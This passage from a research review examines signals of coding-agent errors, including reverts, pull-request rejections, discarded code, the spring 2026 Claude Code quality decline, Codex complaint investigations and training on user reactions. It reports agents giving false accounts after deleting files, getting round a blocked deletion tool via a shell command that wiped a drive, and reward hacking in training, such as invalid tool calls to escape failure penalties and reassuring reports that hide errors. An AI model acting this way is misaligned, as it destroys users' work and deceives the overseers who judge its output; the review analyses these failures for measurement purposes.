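The low revert rates for Claude Code and Aider may partly reflect the work people give them. All three agents' commits mention bug fixes more often than human commits do, and a small repair to a known bug may be safer than a new feature. Similarly, Linux developers reverted 2.81% of handmade patches but about 0.3% of tool-assisted patches, according to *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction*. The tools may have produced better patches or handled simpler problems.

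Developers who use agents may also differ from those who don't. In Yan and colleagues' model for predicting which commits would be reverted, facts about the developer, such as the number of earlier commits, were more useful than facts about the change or its message. If a project's most experienced developers use Claude Code, the commits they make with it could have a low revert rate because of their judgement. Comparing the same developer's commits with and without the agent would help to separate the agent's effect from the developer's.

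A team can have few reverts because careful review keeps bad changes from being merged, or because it rarely looks at its code and doesn't notice the problems. Much of the recorded review of agent code comes from other agents. In projects with both agent and human pull requests, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 58% of the reviewed agent pull requests had only automated reviewers and 8% had only human ones. For human pull requests, the figures were 53% and 25%. Some people may have read the code without leaving a comment.

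Some pull requests are merged too quickly for anyone to read much of the code. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that the median time to merge for agents' merged performance pull requests was 0.03 hours, or about two minutes, compared with 2.65 hours for humans' pull requests.

Teams may also repair agent code instead of reverting it, especially if an agent can do the repair. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a language model to find later pull requests that fixed a specific earlier change. A person checked some of its positive findings, and 90% were correct. Within 30 days, 3.7% of merged agent pull requests had received such a fix, compared with 2.3% of human ones. In projects with both kinds of pull request, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent ones (plausible range 1.10 to 2.39). These results come mostly from Codex, Devin and Copilot, so they don't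 contradict the low revert rate for Claude Code, but they show that a revert rate can miss a large part of the repair work.

In the same study, the number of commits before a merge was a possible early warning. Within a project, an agent pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix after the merge. Many commits may mean that the agent kept getting something wrong, or just that the change was large.

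Another problem is that Git often doesn't show that an agent was involved. Searching only for the account Claude Code uses would have found 3.3% of the commits Khosravani and Mockus linked to the agent. Codex commits are even harder to identify. A separate dataset lists more than 800,000 Codex pull requests, but the census found only 843 Codex commits, because squashing removed the agent's name. Many commits that look human therefore contain agent code. If that code behaves like the labelled agent code, counting it as human makes the difference between agents and people look smaller than it is.

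Disclosed and undisclosed agent work may differ, though. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that, within the same repositories, developers merged pull requests that disclosed agent involvement 8.4 percentage points less often than human ones, but merged those with undisclosed involvement only 2.1 points less often. Reviewers may distrust the label, or people may take more care with agent work that they submit as their own.

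Even a direct measure of how long code lasts does not settle whether agents do better than people. Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines from merged pull requests and analysed them in 88 ways. Code from developer-supervised agents, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Devin works more independently, and in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects, people or agents changed its code sooner than human code. This remained true in only three comparisons once the researchers allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, and chance alone could produce that many.

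### Rejected pull requests

A rejected pull request is one that a person or program closed without merging. The rejection comes before the code enters the shared project, so it can still prevent harm. Four studies have looked at why pull requests are rejected.

Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from human developers. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, included only pull requests with at least one human comment. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, looked only at bug fixes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covered 600 rejections of various kinds.

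| Study | Rejections examined | No clear reason or no real review | Reasons that point to faulty work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 654 | 67.9% | About 1% (bugs or broken compatibility) |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33.1% | 35.7% (failed tests or checks, or a reviewer said the change didn't work) |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 49.3% | 6.9% (failed tests or checks) and 5.6% (incorrect or incomplete fix) |
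| *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* | 600 | 38% (abandoned by reviewers) | 22% (problems with the code) |

The estimates of faulty work differ so much mainly because the studies used different evidence. Nakashima and colleagues relied on what people wrote in the discussion, while Peralta and colleagues also counted a failed automatic test as a sign of agent error. Peralta and colleagues' share would be 36% if none of their unexplained rejections involved an agent error, and 69% if all of them did.

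Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation for 62.4% of rejected human pull requests, compared with 69.0% of rejected agent ones. We can therefore learn little about agents in particular from a pull request being closed without a comment.

Many rejections have nothing to do with the code. In Nakashima and colleagues' sample, 32.1% of Devin's rejected pull requests were closed for inactivity, often automatically by Devin itself, which in one case commented that there had been no activity for more than seven days. One developer opened a pull request only to see how Copilot would handle the task and never meant to merge it. Abujadallah and colleagues found that 7.5% of the rejected bug fixes in their sample failed because the agent became unreachable, produced no code or broke down in some other way.

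These differences matter to a manager who compares agents by rejection rate. In the dataset that Nakashima and colleagues sampled, developers or programs rejected about 45% of Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's. If a third of Devin's rejections were closures for inactivity, about 30% of its pull requests were rejected for other or unknown reasons, which is still about twice Codex's rate. But the agents may also do different work in different projects.

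A rejection is more informative when it comes with an explanation. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which the main problem in rejected pull requests with review comments was code that didn't work properly. An analyst looking for serious errors could start with rejections that have comments and with failed tests, and set aside pull requests closed without comment.

Acceptance is just as hard to interpret. Peralta and colleagues found that 79.1% of merged agent pull requests showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any. Among Codex's merged pull requests, 165 of 167 showed no such sign. Some of these pull requests were probably good enough to merge, but reviewers may have only glanced at others.

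Rejections and reverts can also move in opposite directions. A team that starts reviewing more strictly will reject more pull requests and may later revert fewer. Its rejection rate would look worse even though the project had become safer.

### Code that never reaches a commit

Developers discard much of an agent's code before committing. Baumann and colleagues compared the lines agents wrote in SWE-chat sessions with the lines that ended up in commits, and found that 59.4% survived. People deleted or left out about 30% of the agents' code, and agents replaced about 8% themselves, often because a user had asked them to redo something.

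Discarded code isn't always wrong. An agent may write a short script to investigate a bug that nobody needs once the bug is fixed. A developer may also ask for two versions of a page and keep the better one. The 40% of code that never reached a commit is therefore an upper limit on the share people rejected, and is probably well above the share that contained errors.

When the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% when the developer and the agent shared the work. Baumann and colleagues say that the agent may have produced code closer to what users wanted, or that users may have checked it less. The second explanation is plausible because the commits written almost entirely by the agent also had the most security findings per line.

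Careless review can raise the survival rate. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines for each of two developers, and 100 lines in each set are faulty. One developer finds and deletes 80 faulty lines, so 92% of the code survives. The other deletes nothing, so 100% survives, including every error. A manager who measured quality by survival rate would prefer the second result.

Recent figures from Cursor fit either explanation. According to TraeAI, a site that summarises AI news, the share of accepted AI code still present after 60 minutes rose from about 76% to 81% in 2026. Hyrax (2026), quoting the same Cursor report, says that the share of agent changes committed without being separately accepted by hand rose from 7% on January 1 to 36.3% on May 16. Cursor (2026) also reports that the median pull request more than doubled in size from early January. Agents may have improved over those months,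 but developers were also approving a smaller share of changes individually and merging larger pull requests. Reverts typically take days or weeks, so an hour is also too short to reveal most defects.

### No published counts of restores

No tool maker or researcher appears to have published how often users restore checkpoints. SWE-chat contains more than 54,000 checkpoints, but these are saved states that the logging tool links to commits, so they don't show how often users went back to one.

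Developers probably removed some of the discarded code by restoring a checkpoint. If a developer restores files to their state before a failed redesign, the agent's lines never reach a commit, and the result looks the same as if the developer had deleted them by hand. Restoring only the conversation would leave the code unchanged.

A count of restores would not show how much work each one undid, because checkpoints miss many changes made by shell commands. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes an exception for files the agent has already edited with its own tools. Two restores after the same failed task could therefore bring back different amounts of code. To judge whether restores are a useful warning of errors, a tool maker would need to record what the user restored, how many lines changed, what the user asked for next and whether defects followed.

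## Problem reports and incident cases

A project's history shows when a team removed code, but usually not who first noticed a problem. For a few incidents, users and companies have published enough dated evidence to check whether objections came before the harm. The best documented incident occurred in the spring of 2026, when Claude Code got worse for many people at once.

### The Claude Code decline of spring 2026

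In early March 2026, users began complaining that Claude Code had become less capable. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Two of them affected the model's reasoning, the working text it produces before acting.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 (34 days) | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
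| A bug discarded earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 (15 days) | The agent became forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools |
| A new instruction told the model to write less | April 16 to April 20 (4 days) | The quality of the code fell |

Anthropic's own tests had given little warning. They showed only slightly worse results at medium effort, which the company accepted in return for faster answers. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because it affected only sessions that had been left idle. Weeks of testing found no problem with the instruction to write less, but a wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop.

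Anthropic thanks users who sent reports or posted reproducible examples for making it possible to find and fix the problems. It found the third fault through its own wider tests, but it ran them as part of the investigation that the complaints had prompted.

The complaints came after the decline began, but early enough that acting on them could have prevented most of it. The lower effort setting stayed in place for 34 days, so a complaint in the first week came about four weeks before Anthropic reversed the change. Most users kept the medium setting even after the company made it more visible, so an analyst who tracked only setting changes might have concluded that users were content.

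Anthropic was slow to accept that something was wrong. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's early statements implied that users were largely to blame. On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed a public complaint on GitHub with an analysis of 6,852 session files. *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on April 6. Anthropic restored the higher effort setting the next day but attributes that decision to feedback from many customers.

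Most of the documented harm was wasted work. One developer who hadn't known about the new setting wrote that he lost perhaps a day because of it. Nobody appears to have published a count of outages or data losses from the decline, so the case is mainly a test of whether objections track a broad drop in quality.

### One developer's interruptions

The session files behind the complaint appear to belong to Laurenzo's collaborator Ben Vanik. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, Vanik (2026) had Claude analyse 234,760 tool calls recorded between January 30 and April 1.

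| Period | Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | Changes in effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 0.9 | None of the three |
| February 13 to March 7 | 1.9 | Lower effort, for the last four days |
| March 8 to March 23 | 5.9 | Lower effort |
| March 24 to April 1 | 11.4 | Lower effort, and the reasoning bug from March 26 |

The interruption rate rose more than twelvefold. Other counts in the analysis imply about 16,000 tool calls in the first period, and so only about 15 interruptions, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large rise. The rate for March 8 to 23 was already more than six times the first period's rate, and Anthropic didn't restore the higher effort setting until two weeks later.

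The share of prompts with frustrated wording rose less sharply, from 5.8% before March 8 to 9.8% afterwards. Vanik wrote about 160 prompts a day in the later period. If every prompt were independent, about three days would have been enough to tell the two rates apart. It would take longer than that because one bad session can produce several frustrated prompts.

The dates don't fit the three changes perfectly. Of the 23 days in the second period, 19 came before March 4, yet the interruption rate for the period was twice the earlier one. Vanik ran many more agents in early March, so most of that period's tool calls may date from its last week. But the agent's file reads per edit also fell before any of the three changes, from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 a week later. The data end before April 16, so they can't show how users reacted to the instruction to write less.

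Vanik's way of working was less consistent than the "very consistent, high complexity work environment" Laurenzo describes in PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he expanded to five to ten or more, across ten projects. After March 8 he largely gave this up and went back to supervising single sessions. Someone watching one session will see mistakes they would miss while ten are running, so part of the later rise in interruptions probably reflects closer attention.

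Vanik also used a script that looked for phrases suggesting that the agent was avoiding work, such as "known limitation" or "should I continue", and made the agent carry on. The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. The lack of earlier firings means little, because the analysis gives no installation date and describes the script as unnecessary in that period. Vanik proposes tracking such corrections across all users as a leading indicator, but the script would also produce false alarms. It treats every mention of an "existing bug" as an excuse, and another developer reported that Claude had correctly identified bugs that predated its work.

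The claimed 80-fold increase in requests to the model between February and March is unreliable because the February log is almost certainly incomplete. The analysis counts 5,608 prompts in February but only 1,498 requests, although a prompt normally needs at least one request.

### Detecting the decline and explaining it

Vanik blamed the decline on Anthropic reducing the model's reasoning. Claude Code began hiding some of the reasoning from saved transcripts on March 5 and hid all of it a week later. Vanik treated the match between these dates and the decline as strong evidence.

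Cherny replied that the change affected only what users could see. If he is right, the change was harmless but began one day after the effort setting was lowered, which did cause harm. Both changes fit the dates of the complaints almost equally well, so the timing alone could not show which was responsible.

The analysis also estimated the length of the model's reasoning from the signature that each block of reasoning carries. Where both were visible, their lengths were closely correlated (0.97). By late February, the estimated length of the reasoning had fallen by 67%. Cherny pointed to the lower effort setting and to a February 9 change that let the model decide how long to reason. Only the February 9 change came early enough to explain a fall in February.

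Cherny then read five transcripts that another user had submitted. In the turns where the model had made up facts, such as a version number, he found no reasoning, even though the effort was set to high. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. This supports a link between missing reasoning and errors, but the user had submitted these sessions because something went wrong, so they can't show how common the problem was. Cherny suggested a setting that forces a fixed amount of reasoning. One user reported a huge improvement, and another got the same poor results as before.

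Anthropic's final explanation doesn't include this problem. The March 26 bug did delete reasoning, but only reasoning the model had already written. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's blog post that had accepted parts of the earlier explanation, concludes that the measurements were accurate and that some of the proposed causes were wrong. That seems fair for the interruptions and file reads, but not for the count of requests. A jump in interruptions can show that an experienced user is having more trouble, but not whether the cause is a lower effort setting, a software bug, or harder work.

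Outside measurements of code quality were also mixed. Nolan reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in quality, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks. Veracode found that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its test tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. But Veracode compared models, while the decline came from faults in the product around them.

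### Why the complaints looked like ordinary variation

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times. If one user in ten was affected, and the share of frustrated prompts rose among them as it did in Vanik's logs, the share across all users would rise only from 5.8% to 6.2%. With millions of prompts, that rise would be too large to be chance, but a new release or an influx of beginners could easily cause one just as large.

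Anthropic was already measuring user frustration in Claude Code, whose source contains a pattern-matcher that flags prompts with swear words or phrases such as "this sucks". Developers found it when they examined the code. Scientific American describes it as a measure of the product's health that doesn't affect the model's replies. According to Futurism, Cherny confirmed that his team charts the results. Anthropic has not published the chart, so outsiders can't check whether the results changed in March.

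A similar delay had occurred in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that users' complaints about Claude looked like normal variation at first, before Anthropic found three separate bugs. Anthropic announced on September 12, in *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's explanation that its tests missed those bugs because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake, so the final result can still look fine. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. A problem report therefore gives engineers permission to read what happened, which a count of interruptions doesn't. Cherny could examine the five transcripts in April because a user had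 sent him their feedback numbers.

People running agents without supervision may notice a decline in quality much later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a user who found that drops in quality were obvious in interactive work but went unnoticed in automated pipelines until several tasks later. If more customers automate their work, a decline of the same size could produce fewer complaints and do more damage before anyone objects.

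### A wave of complaints without one large fault

Complaints about OpenAI's Codex increased after the release of a new model on September 15, 2025. OpenAI found no obvious problem in its own use of the tool or in its main product measures. It still assigned a team to investigate, moved its staff to the same setup as customers and improved the command for sending feedback. Engineers could then trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run the model, and they began sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

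*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) found several smaller faults but no single large one that would explain a steady decline.

| What the team examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| Replies that changed language in mid-sentence | A bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions |
| Whether users came back, and test results for each type of hardware | Slightly worse performance on some older machines |
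| Complaints about lost context | Quality fell when the tool summarised a long conversation several times |
| Complaints about slow work | Average response times had improved, but the agent sometimes retried tasks with ever longer time limits |

The complaints about speed show why a company shouldn't dismiss reports that contradict its averages. Codex was responding faster overall, but a user whose agent kept retrying the same task would have waited longer.

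The team also found that an interruption can itself cause damage. When Codex failed to apply an edit, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again. If the user stopped the agent between those two steps, the file was lost. The interruption would then appear in the log just before the loss and look like a warning rather than a cause.

On January 8, 2026, about ten weeks after OpenAI published these findings, a user reported another fault, along with its cause and a way to reproduce it. A fix followed a day later. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026) traced the fault to a security measure that ran before the program started and first shipped on October 1, 2025. OpenAI's inquiry had not identified it. The fault can't have caused the first complaints, which began in September, but it may have contributed to later ones. Failing to find a major fault therefore doesn't prove that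 the complaints were false alarms.

### 290 reports of damaged files

Users have weeks to notice a general decline in an agent's performance, but a single command can destroy a project in seconds. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm to users, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused any known damage.

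User review played a part in 105 reports, made up of the 80 mentioned earlier that involved automatic approval and the 31 with an unclear prompt (six involved both). In the other 185, the researchers didn't list user review among the causes. Some of those users may never have seen an approval prompt, since the agents Codex, Cursor and OpenCode allow edits within a project by default. An agent can also get around a rule that covers its file tools by running a shell command.

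The 207 reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks contain some information about whether a user could have objected in time. Each percentage in this table covers only the reports where the researchers could determine the answer.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| When did the user notice? | At once (83%), later (10%), not at all (8%) |
| Could the user recover the files or data? | Easily (31%), with a lot of work (29%), only partly or not at all (40%) |
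| How did the agent react? | It carried on as if nothing had happened (68%), apologised (21%) or gave a false account (11%) |

Most of these users noticed the problem immediately. If the first two rows cover the same reports, at least 23% of users did so and still lost something permanently. Their complaints would be accurate signs of a serious error, but could only have helped other people.

The agents' own behavior rarely alerted anyone. Immediately after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred. Deleting code can also make error messages disappear, so the user may briefly think that the agent has fixed the problem.

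### Warnings before a loss

In at least two of the reports, a warning sign other than a user's complaint came before the worst damage. In one, a guardrail blocked the agent's built-in deletion tool, so the agent used the shell's delete command instead, and misplaced quotation marks caused that command to wipe an entire drive. A log might have recorded the first block as a routine rule decision. The block would have been a useful warning if the tool had then paused the agent and asked the user about any further attempt to delete files.

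In the other case, a Cursor user turned off delete protection because it got in the way of the agent cleaning up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. This change of permission setting gave the agent more freedom, and the user had not objected to anything.

An objection can also come after one loss but early enough to prevent another, as the developer's complaint did in the case described earlier, where an agent replaced a store of customer accounts.

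Recovery depended on what the agent had damaged and which copies the user had kept. Some users got their files back with a single Git command, while others lost uncommitted work or personal files they hadn't backed up. A rollback can't undo a leak, because an attacker who has copied a password still has it after the user restores the file. Leaks made up 17% of the 207 reports.

### Which cases become public

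People can only report damage that somebody noticed. Security researchers reported the 8% of cases in which the affected user remained unaware. Many similar leaks have probably gone undiscovered, so the true share of users who notice damage at once is likely well below 83%.

The sample also includes only incidents that someone chose to report. Of the 290, 205 came from GitHub issues, where programmers are much more likely to post than people who are new to coding. The 40% rate of permanent loss could be too low if companies that lose a production database keep quiet about it, or too high if developers who recover a file with one command don't report it.

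Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports, Codex for 61 and Cursor for 37. These counts cannot be used to rank the products because the researchers had no count of how many people used each tool or how many commands it ran.

Problem reports almost never include warnings that led to nothing. Suppose 1,000 people turn off delete protection and one of them loses a project. Only that person is likely to write about it, so readers may think that turning off protection usually ends badly. Researchers would also need data on the other 999 to calculate a false-alarm rate.

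Anthropic found serious faults behind two of the three waves of complaints described here, and OpenAI found several smaller faults behind the third. All three waves were large enough to force an investigation. Smaller waves that faded after a week left no published findings, though some of them may also have had a real cause.

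## Tests that act on users' objections

If users' objections mark real errors, an agent that takes them into account should do better work. Researchers have tested this by replaying old sessions, correcting agents during live sessions, and training models on users' reactions.

### Replaying sessions with a simulated user

Researchers can't simply rerun a recorded session with a new agent, because the user's old messages may no longer fit. For example, a complaint about committing code too early makes no sense if the new agent waited. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim and colleagues therefore used a language model to play the user. For each session, they listed what the user had wanted, what would satisfy each request and what had prompted it. After every turn, the simulated user checks the new agent's work against this list and writes a reply in the real user's style.

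The researchers replayed 89 sessions in which the user had objected to at least one action. They instructed one agent to avoid those actions and another to repeat them. For example, if a user had complained that an agent committed all staged changes without asking, the first agent had to ask which changes to commit and the second had to commit them all.

A model then judged what percentage of the user's goals each agent had met, and the researchers adjusted this figure for the user's effort:

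score = percentage of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

Neither count includes the opening request. If the real user sent five messages, an agent that meets 80% of the goals scores 120 when the simulated user sends three and 60 when it sends seven. The adjustment can reverse a ranking. When Kim and colleagues compared models, Kimi K3 met slightly more goals than GPT-6 Luna (58.7% against 57.9%) but scored lower (66.2 against 71.7) because it needed more messages from the simulated user.

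The agent that avoided the disliked actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. It did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, this is only weak evidence that objections mark real errors. The simulated user's list comes from the same recording as the objections, so an agent that repeats a disliked action will often draw another complaint, which lowers its score even if the final code is just as good. Kim and colleagues also designed the test to compare simulated users, and assumed that a realistic one would favour the agent that avoided the objections. With three other simulated users, that agent won only 51–56% of the comparisons, which could easily be chance.

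The agent also had unusually good information, because its instructions described what this user would dislike in this session. A company would have to apply users' past objections to new tasks, where they may not fit.

The simulated user was fairly realistic but made mistakes. In about half of the replays, it asked for work the real user had never requested. Sixteen people who replayed their own sessions said 49% of its messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. It also treated anything the real user hadn't objected to as acceptable, so it didn't penalize an agent for repeating a security flaw the real user had missed.

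### Correcting agents in live sessions

Meta has tested corrections on real work. Engineers using its coding tool can mark an agent's work "Like" or "Dislike". For *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), researchers sorted the agents' failures in hundreds of disliked sessions into categories and built a detector for each. They then ran the detectors on about 43,000 ordinary sessions.

| Category | Example | Share of sessions |
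|---|---|---|
| Ignored instructions | The agent leaves out something the user asked for | 16.0% |
| Unrequested changes | It edits files unrelated to the request | 6.6% |
| Infinite loops | It keeps reading the same unchanged file | 5.2% |
| Failed tool calls | It repeats a command with the wrong arguments | 14.0% |
| Any of these | | 29.2% |

Each detector is a language model that reads the session so far. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% of each detector's flags to be correct, but a detector can meet that standard no matter how many failures it misses. The categories come from work that users disliked, so they leave out errors that users rarely notice.

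The system checks the agent at regular intervals while it works. If it detects a failure, it adds an instruction that the user doesn't see. In one session, an engineer asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent started reading the code itself. The system added an instruction to run the tool, and the agent then completed the task.

A model classified the agent as having recovered in 90.9% of sessions with one correction and 79.1% of sessions with several. The first figure is high partly because an agent that keeps making the same mistake usually gets another correction, which moves its session into the second group. The overall rate was 85%. Some agents would have recovered without help, as the researchers saw when a correction arrived late.

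Comparisons with uncorrected sessions are more informative. In one trial, the detectors found a failure in 15.1% of checks when the system corrected the agent and in 18.6% when it only monitored the agent. Nanda and colleagues also ran a 15-day experiment in which half of the tool's live traffic received corrections. In that half, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session, failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07% of all calls, and the amount of text the model processed fell by 5.3%.

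The fall in interventions is small, given that the system detects failures in nearly a third of sessions and most agents reportedly recover. Many agents probably recover without help, and engineers often step in for unrelated reasons, such as a change of plan. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that objections contain useful information, because Meta compared corrected and uncorrected sessions over the same period. The comparison doesn't show whether the code had fewer defects or whether the corrections prevented serious harm.

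A correction can also make the agent stop and ask the user what to do. If Meta doesn't count users' answers to these questions as interventions, part of the drop in interventions may come from agents asking more often.

### Training on engineers' reactions

A company can also train the model itself on users' reactions. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team used 125,528 conversations between senior engineers at the company and a coding assistant. A language model labelled each reply from an engineer as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous response. It had to quote the words that supported its label and choose neutral when in doubt.

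Some reactions are implicit. A user who accepts the work and immediately adds a new requirement may be approving it, while one who repeats the same request in different words is probably rejecting it. Even counting these, only 3.5% of replies were positive, while 20.0% were negative and 76.6% were neutral. A model trained on these reactions therefore learns much more about what users dislike than what they like.

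The labelling model also judged 98.9% of the evaluations reasonable. This figure is somewhat uncertain because the team had removed long tool outputs from the conversations, so the model often couldn't check whether users were right when they said a fix had failed.

The team compared two main ways of training on these conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate every response, including those users rejected. Span-KTO makes the model less likely to produce rejected responses and more likely to produce approved ones, and still teaches it to imitate the neutral ones.

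| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Span-KTO |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real Python projects) | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (repairs in other languages) | About 37.8% | 45.6% |
| Aone-bench (an internal engineering test) | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| OctoBench (following instructions in coding tasks) | 62.3% | 67.4% |

These gains are good evidence that engineers' objections often mark real mistakes. The two SWE-bench tests run the repaired code, so a model can't do better on them just by pleasing users. Some of the gain may come from the training method rather than the engineers' reactions. Repeating the training with shuffled labels would show how much.

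Simply discarding rejected responses lowered the model's average score on three SWE-bench tests to 37.2%, from 41.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. A rejected response can still contain a lot of good work, because the label covers everything the agent did for one request. If an agent working on the online shop found the right files and fixed the discount but then broke the sales tax, the user's objection would count against all three steps.

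### Why feedback from chat users looked less useful

In an earlier study of general chat, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi got worse results. They took conversations in which users had been unhappy with an answer and had a stronger model write two replacements, one from the original question alone and one that also took the user's complaint into account. They then trained smaller models on each set of replacements.

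Using the complaints helped in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions, it hurt in all four, and one model's score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

Feedback was also hard to detect. A model that labelled every message in a conversation found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Some of the feedback was praise for complying with a harmful request, and training on it would encourage the model to comply again.

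In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the way researchers evaluate answers hides much of the benefit of feedback. They asked models to improve faulty answers with and without feedback. Some answers came from real conversations, and others contained errors the researchers had planted. In one, they removed the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only inactive ones.

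| Faulty answers | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then examined real conversations where only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem. A stronger model, asked to pick the better answer, chose that one in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. It was especially unreliable on problems that models couldn't fix without feedback. Studies that use such a judge, or a similar scoring model, as Liu and colleagues did in part of their work, may therefore underestimate the value of feedback.

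These results also have weaknesses. For real conversations, "fixed" means that the new answer addressed the user's complaint, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint. The automatic check also agreed poorly with human reviewers on these conversations. It agreed well on the planted errors, but the feedback on those errors came from the model that had planted them, so that feedback was almost always right, whereas real users are sometimes wrong.

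Users also have different tastes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether each piece of feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and only 47.9% fell into that group. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't found an error in the recipe. Coding has similar cases, such as a team's preference for plain if-statements.

The Qwen team may have gotten better results partly because its users were senior engineers who could run the code and explain what was wrong. Liu and colleagues studied a mixed group of chat users, some of whom were testing the models. The two teams also used different training methods and tests, which may explain some of the difference.

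### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor trains its models on how people respond to them in its code editor. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe this for Tab, which suggests code as the user types. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces varied outputs and training favours those that earn a higher reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

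0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 25. Rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Making fewer suggestions probably helped users here, since they lost few useful ones and had fewer distractions. But you couldn't tell from the rejection count alone whether the model had also stopped making useful suggestions.

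Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can turn users' responses to Composer, its model for coding agents, into rewards and release an updated model as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

These gains are hard to interpret because the measures are probably close to what the training rewarded. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users even if the code was no better. An agent could raise the share of its edits that last by attempting only easy changes.

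### When fewer objections become the goal

Training a model to score well on a measure makes that measure less reliable. *The Verification Horizon* explains that any reward only approximates what people want, so a model can learn to exploit the difference. Penalising a model when users object may reduce its errors, or it may only make users less likely to notice them or complain about them.

Suppose an agent makes errors in 20 of 100 tasks, and users object to half of those errors. New version A makes only 15 errors, and users object to seven or eight. New version B still makes 20, but its reports are so reassuring that users object to only five. Training that only counts objections would favor version B. A lack of objections would also become weaker evidence that the work is correct, because about 16% of version B's tasks without an objection contain an error (15 of 95), compared with about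 11% of the original agent's (10 of 90).

Training can have this effect unintentionally. If responses that hide errors draw fewer complaints, training makes those responses more common. Developers have observed several related distortions.

| Product | What training rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | Good results on tasks, with broken tool calls left out of the data | Make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail |
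| Composer | Good edits, with no penalty for code it didn't write | Ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits |
| A chat model | "Love" reactions from users | Overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" |

In the first case, Cursor threw away training examples with invalid tool calls. Failing a task would normally lower the model's reward, but the model avoided this penalty if it made an invalid call. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

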